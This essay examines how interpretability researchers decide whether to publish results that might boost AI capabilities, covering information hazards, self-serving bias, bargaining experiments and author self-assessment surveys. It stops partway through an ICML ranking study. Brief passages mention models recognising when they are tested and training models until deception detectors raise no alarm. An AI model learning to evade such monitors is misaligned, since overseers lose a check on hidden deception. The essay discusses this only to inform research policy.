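# Self-assessment bias and the unilateralist's curse in decisions to publish interpretability research

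## What an interpretability researcher decides when publishing a result

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Most people who do it hope to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer, because a model's answers alone reveal little about how it reached them. Some results could also help other people build more powerful systems or misuse existing ones, and the researcher who has such a result usually decides whether to publish it. That decision can go wrong in two ways. Researchers gain from publishing, so they may underestimate the risks of their own work. And when several teams have similar results and any one of them can publish, the most optimistic team decides for all the others, even if every team is honest and unbiased. Philosophers call this second problem the unilateralist's curse.

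Suppose three university researchers have spent some months working out how a language model performs one general computation, which is finding the earlier passage in a long text that is relevant to the word it is about to produce. They can describe the mechanism in two pages, and they have code that locates it in other models. They have also noticed that a slightly different design would do the same job with fewer operations. They could publish all of this, publish the mechanism without the remark about design, show a draft to a few colleagues, or keep everything to themselves.

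The team is imaginary, but similar results exist on a smaller scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A person might do such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a strategy built on Fourier transforms, which express numbers through waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. That finding was unlikely to help anyone build a better product. The imaginary team's decision is harder because it has explained something that commercial models do all the time.

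### What the research consists of

A model's abilities form during training rather than being programmed directly by engineers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes them as forming inside vast matrices of billions of numbers. Amodei heads Anthropic, an AI company with a large interpretability group. Reading the numbers one at a time does not help much, because most single neurons respond to many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons that each represent one concept, which they call features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

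Probing means picking a concept in advance and testing whether some pattern of activity inside the network tracks it. Steering means strengthening or weakening such a pattern to change what the model does. When Anthropic amplified a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Circuit analysis means tracing how features act on one another in sequence. When a model that Anthropic studied was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin".

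These methods reveal different amounts about how a network is built. A probe can flag a worrying pattern without explaining where it comes from, and may pick up a mere correlation. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, nevertheless told 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that he had become a convert to probes, which he called simple, boring and effective. That December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained why his team had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. One of its examples was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering had done better than more complex methods. If more of the field follows him, more teams will have practical tools and fewer will have a general explanation like the imaginary team's.

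The field also aims, in part, to build better models. Sharkey and colleagues count a network's decision-making as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals, such as improving network design. They also list improving how models train and run among the field's aims. The usual term for the worry, "capabilities externality", refers to safety research unintentionally making AI systems more powerful, but some interpretability work is at least partly intended to do so.

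### How a result could make models more capable

The fullest early treatment of whether to publish interpretability research is a forum post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023). Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that looks for the mechanisms behind a model's general abilities. The post describes three ways a result could lead to a more capable model. Several people had already raised this concern, and Hobbhahn and Chan talked to many colleagues before writing the post.

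Most directly, the research itself could yield an improvement if a network redesigned to be easier to read turned out to be better or cheaper. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of this happening. Their closest example was work that made a network more readable with almost no loss of performance.

A result can also motivate somebody else's design. Two papers on more capable architectures, one of which introduced a language model called H3, cited Anthropic's work on induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed it. Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came after it. The imaginary team's finding closely resembles them, and its remark about a more efficient design would save a reader one step of reasoning.

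An interpretability tool could also speed up model development. Developers who can reliably check whether a model has learned a given concept do not need to run a long round of tests after each change, so they can make the next change sooner. A tool could have this effect without containing any new idea about architecture, so a cautious write-up of the theory would not prevent it.

Hobbhahn and Chan concede that, apart from those two papers, they could credit interpretability with very few capability gains. Most advances in capability came from high-level insight and trial and error, with little detailed understanding of networks. This doesn't reassure them, because they think a tool that explains models better will help safety and capability in rough proportion. The lack of harm so far may only mean that interpretability was too immature to be useful. The argument is plausible, but it makes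 a clean record weak evidence of safety, while a bad record would be strong evidence of danger. An author can learn little from either about a particular result.

Hobbhahn and Chan also list dangers they consider much less important than the gain in capabilities. Publication could add to the general excitement about AI, and future models may read about the methods people use to inspect them. If researchers publish their best methods for detecting deception, developers might also train models until those methods raise no alarm, which would leave the kinds of deception nobody had thought of. Amodei has a similar worry from the developer's side. He wants interpretability to serve as an independent check on a model, like a hidden exam, and warns that training directly on its outputs would destroy that independence.

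Such risks are information hazards, which Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as risks that arise from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, when the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A result can therefore be hazardous even if it is true and the science is good. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his categories, separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea can create risk without a detailed specification. It also lists attention hazards, where drawing attention to something already known raises the risk. Most interpretability findings that could help a developer look like idea hazards. If so, publishing the paper but holding back the code reduces the risk less than it seems to, because a competent developer who reads that a cheaper design exists,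 and roughly why, can write the code.

### What publishing is good for

There is also a strong case for publishing, which Hobbhahn and Chan put first. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, probably needs many people to read and build on each other's work. Circulating results privately excludes newcomers and people without connections. Papers at mainstream conferences attract researchers who had never heard of the field. Teams that expect outside readers also tend to check their findings more carefully and explain them better, and some of those readers will find mistakes. Interpretability suits academic journals and conferences unusually well because it is less speculative than much other safety research.

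One commenter on the post thought these benefits were reason enough to publish, arguing that so few people work on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that almost any published interpretability result improves the balance. Amodei reaches a compatible conclusion because he thinks the work is urgent. He describes a race between interpretability and the growing power of models, and urges academics, independent scientists and even competing companies to join in. He also says that Anthropic means to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, which is evidence that the field's results have value to people who sell models.

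Publishing a result that increases capabilities is not necessarily a mistake, either. The imaginary team's finding might lead to models that are cheaper to run and easier to inspect. Hobbhahn and Chan think a world with such models might be better than one in which developers reach the same capabilities through scale and trial and error, though they expect developers to quickly modify the new designs in ways that make them opaque again.

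Researchers have reason to be cautious because nobody can take a release back. Readers download copies, web archives keep others, and someone who remembers the method can rebuild it. A team that withholds its result can still release it next year, though any benefits will come later. Most findings do little good or harm, but a handful, like the original transformer paper, change a great deal. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore argue that an author who has published five minor results without harm should not conclude that a major one will go equally well.

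### Degrees of release

Publication is a matter of degree, and Hobbhahn and Chan arrange the options by effort and size of readership:

1. A private document or preprint, which the authors send to a small circle of people they trust to keep it confidential. Newcomers to the field are usually not in that circle.
2. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two public discussion sites where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment.
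3. A paper on arXiv, the open repository where most AI papers appear. Academics seldom count anything less as research.
4. A conference paper, which brings academic reputation and the widest and most mixed readership.

Most readers of a conference paper will care more about improving models than about making them safe. Authors can choose a more limited release, but they do not control how far a post spreads. A Twitter thread about Nanda's work on grokking (when a network that seemed only to memorise suddenly starts to generalise) brought a forum post to much of the academic field. An author who chooses a limited release should therefore be able to accept a much wider audience.

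Hobbhahn and Chan recommend "differential publishing", in which researchers share work with high potential for capabilities with a few trusted people and organisations first, and share work with low potential widely. They make five suggestions for doing this. Researchers should be cautious by default, since they cannot unpublish. They should ask which readers they want, because most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, while the remaining benefits are vaguer or, like citations, personal. They should also weigh the particular project. Foundational insights carry the most risk because they can change architectures or training, probes carry less, and a paper that finds one more circuit of a known type carries very little. Researchers who are unsure should ask someone more senior. Those doing a first project without a mentor should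 not worry much, since such a project is very unlikely to do serious harm.

By these standards, the imaginary team should start with the private document, because its finding is foundational and the remark about design is a detail that a developer could use. But the team reaches this advice only if it classifies its own work correctly, and the advice to ask a senior colleague applies only to authors who feel unsure. A team that is confidently wrong about its result would follow all five suggestions and publish. The team also cannot rely on the senior colleague to know the answer, since the views of the experts whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted ranged from publishing nearly everything to sharing results only within a closed community.

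### Who decides now

A university team can still put a paper on arXiv without asking anyone whether the release is wise. Researchers inside the large AI companies have less say over publication than they did in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times described new rules at Google DeepMind, which include a six-month embargo on certain papers and several required approvals before publication, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the changes aim to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Later that year, Meta began requiring additional review before FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, could publish, Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on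 Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, some employees saw this as a limit on their scientific freedom, and LeCun, Meta's top AI researcher, was at odds with the company over the rules.

The evidence on how OpenAI and Anthropic handle publication comes mostly from employees' recollections. The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects several of them. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on extreme risks does get published, though he acknowledged that he may be better than most at ignoring pressure. Both statements may be right, because French-Owen mainly meant practical work on problems like abuse and hate speech. Steven Adler, a former employee, did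 meet resistance to work that drew attention to extreme risks. At Anthropic, a senior researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, although some work still stayed internal. Another said in 2025 that researchers are "generally very free to publish things" and that teams weigh the usefulness of a result against the effort of writing it up.

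These arrangements should not be mistaken for review for public risk. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists interpretability techniques that point to possible model optimisations among the legitimate reasons for secrecy, but the motives that sources describe at DeepMind are commercial. A commercial reviewer might well block a harmless paper that helps a rival, or approve a risky one that does not. A company may also use a withheld technique on its own models, in which case secrecy keeps the gain from competitors but does not stop the technique from making AI more powerful. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities of concern. From what they have made public, the agreement does not appear to cover safety techniques.

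Researchers outside the companies have proposed more deliberate rules. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reviews the literature and makes recommendations for laboratories deciding how widely to share their findings, methods and models. Such rules bind only those who adopt them, and the three people at the university still decide based on their own estimate.

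### Two ways for the estimate to go wrong

Write V* for the true net value of publishing a given result: all the good that publication would do in the world, minus all the harm, compared with not publishing. If V* is above zero, the team should publish. The team does not know V*. It has a risk judgement, an estimate of V*, which can miss in two ways:

estimate = V* + b + d

Here b is bias, the part of the error that leans consistently in one direction, and d is random error, which varies unpredictably from person to person and averages to zero. Researchers who want to publish tend to see the risks of publishing as small, which makes b positive. Whether a researcher happened to read an alarming paper last week affects d.

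To see why the distinction matters, suppose five researchers judge the same result and V* is −2 on an arbitrary scale, so publishing would do moderate harm.

| | Five estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random error only | +2, −3, −2, −6, −1 | −2 |
| Bias of +3 only | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 |
| Both | +5, 0, +1, −3, +2 | +1 |

With random error alone, one researcher of the five would publish, and the remedy is to compare notes, since the average comes out right. With bias alone the five agree perfectly and are all wrong. Asking five more people with the same stake would produce five more estimates of +1. What helps is a judge who lacks the bias, and a single one would do. With both kinds of error, averaging settles the disagreement and leaves the group just as wrong as the bias makes it. (The random errors in the table cancel exactly for convenience. Among n real people with independent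 errors, the typical random error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while a bias they share does not shrink at all.)

For interpretability, d is probably large. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that knowledge of networks does not divide neatly into branches for safety and power, and that researchers often learn only years after publication which of the two an insight served. Sometimes they disagree even then. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as an alignment technique. It also made chatbots into a profitable product, and specialists still dispute whether the world gained on balance. Nobody can measure V* directly, so authors get little feedback on the size of their own b.

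Because V* counts benefits as well as harms, withholding a result can be the same kind of error as publishing one. If V* is +2 and an anxious newcomer has a bias of −3, the newcomer estimates the value at −1 and withholds the result. Other people then spend months rediscovering it or release models that it would have made safer. Hobbhahn and Chan met enough newcomers who were this anxious to address a suggestion to them, and another commenter complained that LessWrong rewards caution about capabilities more than is reasonable. Since b can have either sign, a remedy that only makes authors more reluctant to publish would be a poor one. Wrongful withholding is easier to repair than wrongful release, since the team can still publish later, but it is harder to notice because nobody outside the team knows the result exists.

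## How career incentives and motivated reasoning distort a risk judgement

The bias b in a researcher's estimate can have many causes, including temperament, training and the opinions of friends. Career incentives matter more than most because almost every author has them. Colleagues in similar jobs have similar incentives, so they may well share the bias.

### Conflict of interest, motivated reasoning and concealment

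Suppose the lead author of the imaginary team is a doctoral student who will apply for jobs in the autumn. She has a conflict of interest because she has to judge whether to publish, and a strong paper would help her get a job. The conflict comes from her position, so it would exist even if her estimate of V* were exactly right, and a stranger could identify it from her CV.

She now assesses the remark about the cheaper design. She recalls that interpretability has rarely made a model more capable, and that large companies employ plenty of engineers who could find the same trick. Both points are fair, but she doesn't think of the researchers who designed new architectures with induction heads in mind, although she cited their papers last year. She sincerely concludes that the risk is low. Her motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants,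 usually without noticing, has raised her b above zero.

If she were instead concealing the risk deliberately, she might work out that the design would save developers a lot of money, conclude that publishing it would do more harm than good, and still tell her co-authors that the remark is of purely academic interest. Her private estimate would then be accurate and her b would be zero, and only what she tells other people would be wrong.

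Conflicts of interest, lying, and motivated reasoning need different remedies. If a journal makes a researcher declare her job applications, readers learn about the conflict of interest, but her estimate of the risk doesn't change. The threat of punishment may deter her from lying, but it doesn't correct motivated reasoning, because she sincerely believes what she reports. To correct that, she would have to go through the evidence differently, or someone without her stake would have to do it for her.

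### What an author gains from publishing

| Gain | Why it depends on publishing | How it could shift b |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Other researchers can only cite what they can read, and people who build models cite papers too. | Upwards, most of all for results that developers can use |
| Jobs | Hiring committees look at papers. | Upwards, most of all shortly before an application |
| Priority | The credit usually goes to whichever team releases first. | Upwards, because delay looks expensive and "someone else will publish it anyway" becomes an attractive argument |
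| Funding | Funders want to see results before they renew a grant. | Upwards, most of all near the end of a grant |
| Standing inside a company | Colleagues value useful work, whether or not it leaves the building. | Either way |
| Equity | Shares may rise when the company impresses the public, or when it keeps an advantage to itself. | Either way |

Some of these gains favour capability-relevant work. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post who teaches at the University of Melbourne described colleagues who publish many papers at the big machine-learning conferences. The commenter expected that, if persuaded to take up interpretability, these colleagues would do it because it was interesting or likely to bring status, and would drift towards work useful for both safety and capabilities. The commenter still welcomed this, since they would otherwise do capabilities research.

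The field as a whole has a similar incentive. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) drafted advice for a meeting that Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, were organising. He suggested that, to meet fewer sceptics and recruit more talented colleagues, the field should do deeper theory, study phenomena people care about, "book some more concrete wins when it comes to improving models" and diversify away from AI safety. He admitted that looking for a clear path from analysis to improvement might narrow the field's mission. He listed H3, a language model that Hobbhahn and Chan had cited as a capabilities externality, among the field's existing successes. Authors can therefore earn credit for a result because it helps improve models, which is also what makes it risky.

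Potts was giving his own opinion, which is weak evidence of how hiring committees behave. But if credit does work this way, b will differ from paper to paper. Researchers earn little credit for finding one more circuit of a known type but can earn a great deal for a foundational insight, so the bias would be largest where a mistake would do the most harm.

The direction of bias is harder to predict for company employees. A researcher whose shares would gain value from the company's technical lead may prefer to keep a result secret, and may come to believe that secrecy is safer for the public. The same researcher may underestimate the harm of the company using the technique on its own models. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers whose opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected, thought that people who work on risky results should have no stake in any windfall from them. Selling their shares would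 remove the incentive from equity, but they could still gain reputation from a famous paper.

### Incentives to see danger

Other incentives push b below zero. Among people who worry about AI, an author can gain respect by withholding a result, which explains the earlier commenter's complaint about LessWrong. The author also risks little by claiming that a result was too dangerous to publish, because readers cannot inspect the result.

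Thinking that one's result is dangerous is flattering because it implies the result is important. Another commenter was about to publish a paper on mechanistic interpretability and wondered whether it might be risky enough to circulate privately first. The commenter added that the paper might be nothing special, since people naturally overestimate their own work.

Overestimating importance does not in itself change the decision. Write the value of publishing as B − H, where B is the benefit and H the harm. An author who exaggerates both by a factor k arrives at

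k × B − k × H = k × (B − H)

which is above zero exactly when B − H is. The decision feels more momentous, but it comes out the same. It changes only when the author exaggerates one side more than the other. A job applicant may inflate B, while someone whose friends admire caution may inflate H, as some anxious newcomers seem to do.

A university researcher about to apply for jobs probably has a stronger incentive to publish than to withhold. It is hard to say which incentive is stronger for an independent researcher whose readers and funders all worry about AI. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to check someone's judgement, but the checker cannot always infer from it which error to expect.

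### How a wish becomes a judgement

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with directional goals still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only after finding one. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the result. People do not notice that they searched only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted it.

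The search for reasons is selective from the start. In one of Kunda's examples, people who want to believe that they will do well academically may remember more of their past successes than their failures, and may invent theories about why their personality suits them to study. Similarly, the doctoral student remembered the clean record of interpretability and forgot the architectures. Each reason she found was true, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the bias.

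People also ask for less proof when they like the conclusion. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies that used different methods, one finding that the death penalty deterred crime and the other that it did not. Both groups were more critical of the methods in the study that contradicted them, citing faults such as small samples and missing controls. After reading both studies, the two groups disagreed more than before.

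That result has another possible explanation. People can reasonably doubt a study that contradicts what they already believe, even if they don't care which is true. Kunda tried to control for this in a 1987 study, where participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risk as serious. Men, who had less to lose if the article was true, showed no such difference, although they presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine.

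In a later study, Sherman and Kunda gave participants a report that caffeine either worsened or slowed a disease. People with a reason to dislike the finding listed fewer strengths in the method and rated the method less sound. They still noticed which parts of it were good, but gave them less credit than other readers did. This suggests that b has a limit. If the imaginary team's paper contained tested instructions for halving the cost of training, the team would struggle to persuade itself that no developer would care.

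Most interpretability results leave much more room for argument, because the harm depends on who reads the paper, what they build, and whether they would have built it anyway. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that such complexity increases the bias. Their participants negotiated under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money, and tended to think that a fair outcome was one that favoured them. More background information about the dispute strengthened this tendency, and the more biased the two sides were, the longer their strikes lasted. An author who reads more about how a result might spread may therefore find more arguments for either conclusion without getting any closer to V*.

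### Giving people a stake at random

The caffeine studies compared people who already differed in their habits. A cleaner test assigns people a stake at random, and economists have done this with a legal dispute. Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describe the best-known version, which Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer published in 1995. Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and each knew that the other had the same material. A judge who read the same material had awarded $30,560, but the participants did not know this.

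Before negotiating, each participant guessed the judge's award and wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a one-dollar bonus. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, in six rounds, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every round without a deal. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied and each side owed the full legal fees. Participants kept one real dollar for every $10,000 they had at the end.

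The experimenters told some people which side they were on before they read the case. Others read the case and made their guesses first, and learned their roles just before the negotiation. Pairs who knew their roles while reading settled less often. This suggests that the stake affected how they understood the evidence, because the order should not have mattered if a role only made people bargain harder. In their review of these experiments, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) also attributed the bias to selective evaluation of information.

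An interpretability author is like the participants who knew their side from the beginning, because it is difficult to judge one's own result before knowing whose it is.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case to test a remedy. They recruited 98 business students, whose results counted towards a course grade, and asked half to list the weaknesses of their own side before guessing.

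| | No list (26 pairs) | List of own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average number of rounds to settle | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The remaining gap of $4,676 was small enough to be chance. The percentages also come from small samples, with nine failures among 26 pairs and one among 23. Babcock and colleagues acknowledged that participants might have taken a cue from the instructions, which told them that disputants often overlook their own weaknesses and are then disappointed by the judge's decision.

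In earlier experiments by the same group, telling participants about the bias did not reduce it or make them more likely to settle. They expected their opponents to show the bias but seemed to think they were immune.

A later study found that the remedy worked only in part. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, randomly assigned 468 students from twelve American law schools to represent one side of a personal injury case. Those who listed weaknesses made less biased predictions of the judge's ruling, but their opinions about a fair settlement remained biased. The settlement question more closely resembles a risk judgement, because neither a fair settlement nor, in practice, the value of publishing a paper has a correct answer that somebody can look up, as a judge's ruling does.

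Rewarding accuracy may not help much either. Stark and Milyavsky describe a German experiment in which students acted as prosecutors or defence counsel and could earn 100 euros for accurately predicting the court's decision. The money did not reduce their bias. They also describe a failed attempt to repeat the remedy with practising lawyers and their real cases. The researchers suspected that lawyers with more invested in a case were harder to correct.

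Expecting to justify a judgement to other people can reduce bias, but only if the expectation comes early enough. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviewed, people were less swayed by first impressions if they learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement. Learning this after seeing the evidence, just before they gave their judgement, made no difference. A researcher who learns only after finishing a paper that colleagues will question its release has already interpreted most of the evidence.

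### How well the experiments have held up

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, participants who knew their role before they read the case settled less often, and self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect over the original finding. Hippel and Hoeppner considered the replication a success and attributed the smaller effect to the highly controlled setting, but a reader could reasonably judge the replication less favourably.

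*Upset but (almost) correct* (Verrina, 2023) tested a related claim, that people avoid being generous by persuading themselves that others are selfish. It used a larger sample than the original study by Di Tella and colleagues and did not find the effect. If anything, beliefs leaned the other way. After also considering two other replication attempts, Verrina concluded that self-serving beliefs about other people in strategic settings are sensitive to circumstances and hard to capture.

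There is also some evidence from real negotiations. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study in Pennsylvania in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards which other districts were comparable to their own. Both sides were professionals with real money at stake, and each gave answers that favoured itself. Autor cautions that they may have answered strategically, and that some other difference between districts could explain the pattern.

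These studies make it likely that a stake in the outcome can bias judgement, at least where the evidence is open to interpretation, but they do not reliably establish how large the effect is. The original bargaining results are probably too large to use as a guide, and an author's b could be small.

### Why authors do not notice

Even an honest author may fail to detect b by looking inwards. Pronin, Lin and Ross found in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people are poor at detecting their own biases this way. They first asked 24 Stanford students to read neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. The students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9, and the average American's at 6.75.

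Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, but the students still rated themselves as less biased (5.05) than their average classmate (5.85), which cannot be true of the group as a whole. In a third survey, 76 travellers waiting at San Francisco airport also considered themselves less biased than the other travellers.

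The students were more modest about procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. They rated themselves at 5.68 on these and their classmates at 5.05, a difference that could be due to chance. Pronin and colleagues had predicted this because people find out about such faults, for example when they miss a deadline. A researcher who underestimates the risk of a paper may never find out, since any harm would be spread across other people's products and have many other causes too.

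In a follow-up study, participants rated themselves as better than average and then read how this tendency could have affected their answers. They insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective. In another study, participants and a peer took a test of social intelligence, and each judged whether the test was valid. Participants saw self-serving bias in the peer's judgement but not in their own, although the two judgements were similar.

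*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two main explanations for the bias blind spot, beyond the general wish to think well of oneself. People look for bias in their own thoughts but find none, because bias mostly operates outside awareness. They also assume that they see the world as it is, and infer that anyone who disagrees must be biased. Chandrashekar and colleagues later replicated the original blind spot findings in preregistered experiments, where researchers commit to a plan before collecting data, so the evidence for the blind spot is stronger than the evidence for the bargaining results.

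None of this shows that a particular author is biased. An author who claims to be more objective than her colleagues may be right, but most of them would make the same claim about themselves, so her claim gives them little reason to trust her risk judgement.

### From the laboratory to a publication decision

The claim that career incentives cause interpretability researchers to publish things they should not depends on three premises, each with weaker evidence than the one before: the incentives exist, they shift judgement, and the shift is large enough to change decisions.

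Publishing clearly helps an academic career. Incentives inside companies are less clear, and commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about them. One guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company with capabilities. This commenter had found organisations easier to predict from their overall incentives than from the aims of a single team. Another would have been somewhat surprised if managers chose research directions or set performance targets with capabilities in mind, and thought it more likely that the team chose its own research and that the company shaped it through hiring and culture.

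The first commenter then described a milder kind of pressure. People want to do work that excites their colleagues, and colleagues at an AI company are most excited by things that make models more useful. This was probably not the main pressure on the team, but it was probably substantial. By then the two positions were close, since wanting colleagues' approval is a large part of culture. The two sides still disagreed about how much it mattered, and neither had any data, only guesses, general experience of organisations and degrees of surprise. Someone linked to a comment by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, and the participants disagreed about what it showed. Two people discussed odds on whether surveyed machine-learning engineers would recommend Olah's articles, but the survey would have measured how useful the articles were, not how the company treated its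 staff.

Amodei's later remark about commercial advantage confirms the company's interest, but not that anyone on the team feels pressured. Asking the team would not settle this, because people who had absorbed their colleagues' enthusiasms could sincerely say that they chose their own projects. It would be more informative to compare the staff and computing power the company gives to projects with and without an obvious use in its products. But even evidence of pressure to do capabilities work would not show pressure to publish it, because a company that wants an advantage has reason to keep its most useful findings private.

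The evidence that incentives shift judgement comes from other fields, including studies of students and lawyers. Scientific training may not protect interpretability researchers from the same bias. Dan Kahan writes in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that motives can steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some researchers have found expert scientists judging evidence in line with their wish to see exciting conclusions confirmed. It is therefore reasonable to expect the bias in interpretability, but this evidence does not show it directly.

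There is no direct evidence that the shift changes publication decisions. Leaving random error aside, a positive bias changes the decision only when V* lies between −b and zero. An author with a b of +3 would wrongly publish a result with a V* of −2, but would still rightly withhold one with a V* of −8 and rightly publish one with a V* of +4. If b were the same for every paper, a wrongful release caused by bias alone could do no more harm than b. The problem is worse if b grows with the credit a paper brings, because the largest biases would then affect foundational results. Nobody appears to have measured either b or the spread of V* among interpretability papers, so the number of decisions in the range where bias matters is unknown.

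Researchers could measure part of this by adapting the bargaining experiment. Interpretability researchers would read an unpublished result and estimate the risk of releasing it. Half would learn before reading that they could join the paper as authors, and the other half would learn this only after giving their estimate. The average difference between the groups' estimates would show how much the prospect of authorship shifts b. Months of work and a job application would probably shift it more. The closest existing evidence comes from surveys that ask AI researchers about their own papers.

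## How accurately AI researchers rate their own papers and their risks

Several teams have asked AI researchers to assess their own papers, sometimes thousands of researchers at once. They asked about quality because the answers can be compared with later acceptance decisions and citations. The evidence about risk is thinner, consisting mainly of what authors write in their papers about possible harm, which is not always what they think. The ability to judge a paper's quality may also have little to do with the ability to judge its risks, since someone can know how good a result is without knowing what other people will build with it.

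### Predicting acceptance

In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences where researchers submit full AI papers for review. Shortly after the deadline, they asked each author to estimate the probability that the conference would accept the paper, and mentioned that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median estimate was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

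The survey drew answers for only about a quarter of the possible pairs of author and paper, but the people who answered were not unusually successful, since 27% of their answers concerned accepted papers. Forecasts up to about 35% roughly matched the share of papers that the conference accepted. Above that level, forecasts had no relation to acceptance, so a paper whose author gave it a 90% chance did no better than one whose author gave it 50%. In more than 5% of answers, the author gave the paper a 100% chance.

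Experienced authors were only a little better at predicting whether their papers would be accepted. Rastogi and colleagues scored each forecast by squaring its distance from the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower scores are better. Authors senior enough to be asked to oversee reviewers averaged 0.33, and those asked to be ordinary reviewers averaged 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance. Authors who were asked to do neither had a worse average. Answering 50% for every paper would have scored 0.25, which is better than all three averages.

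An author's forecast of acceptance can differ from their opinion of the paper's quality. Authors were told to estimate the conference's decision even if they disagreed with it, and an author may be right that a paper is good but wrong about how reviewers will judge it, since reviewers often disagree with one another. Authors may also have exaggerated their forecasts in case reviewers saw them, although the organisers had promised confidentiality. Gardner and colleagues compared ratings of quality directly in a much smaller survey at an engineering education conference. Three quarters of the 60 authors who responded rated their paper higher than its reviewers did on average. Authors therefore probably overrate quality too, but the NeurIPS figures cannot show by how much.

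The NeurIPS authors knew how rarely papers like theirs succeeded, but most treated their own as an exception. The doctoral student on the imaginary team did the opposite by relying on interpretability's clean record. In both cases, authors gave the general record as much weight as suited them. Telling authors how often papers cause harm may therefore do little to improve their risk judgements, even if somebody could calculate the figure.

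### Ranking one's own papers

Researchers often submit several papers to the same conference, so they can compare their own papers. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked authors to do this at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Right after the deadline, 1,342 authors ranked a total of 2,592 of their own submissions by quality, knowing that the rankings would not affect any decision.

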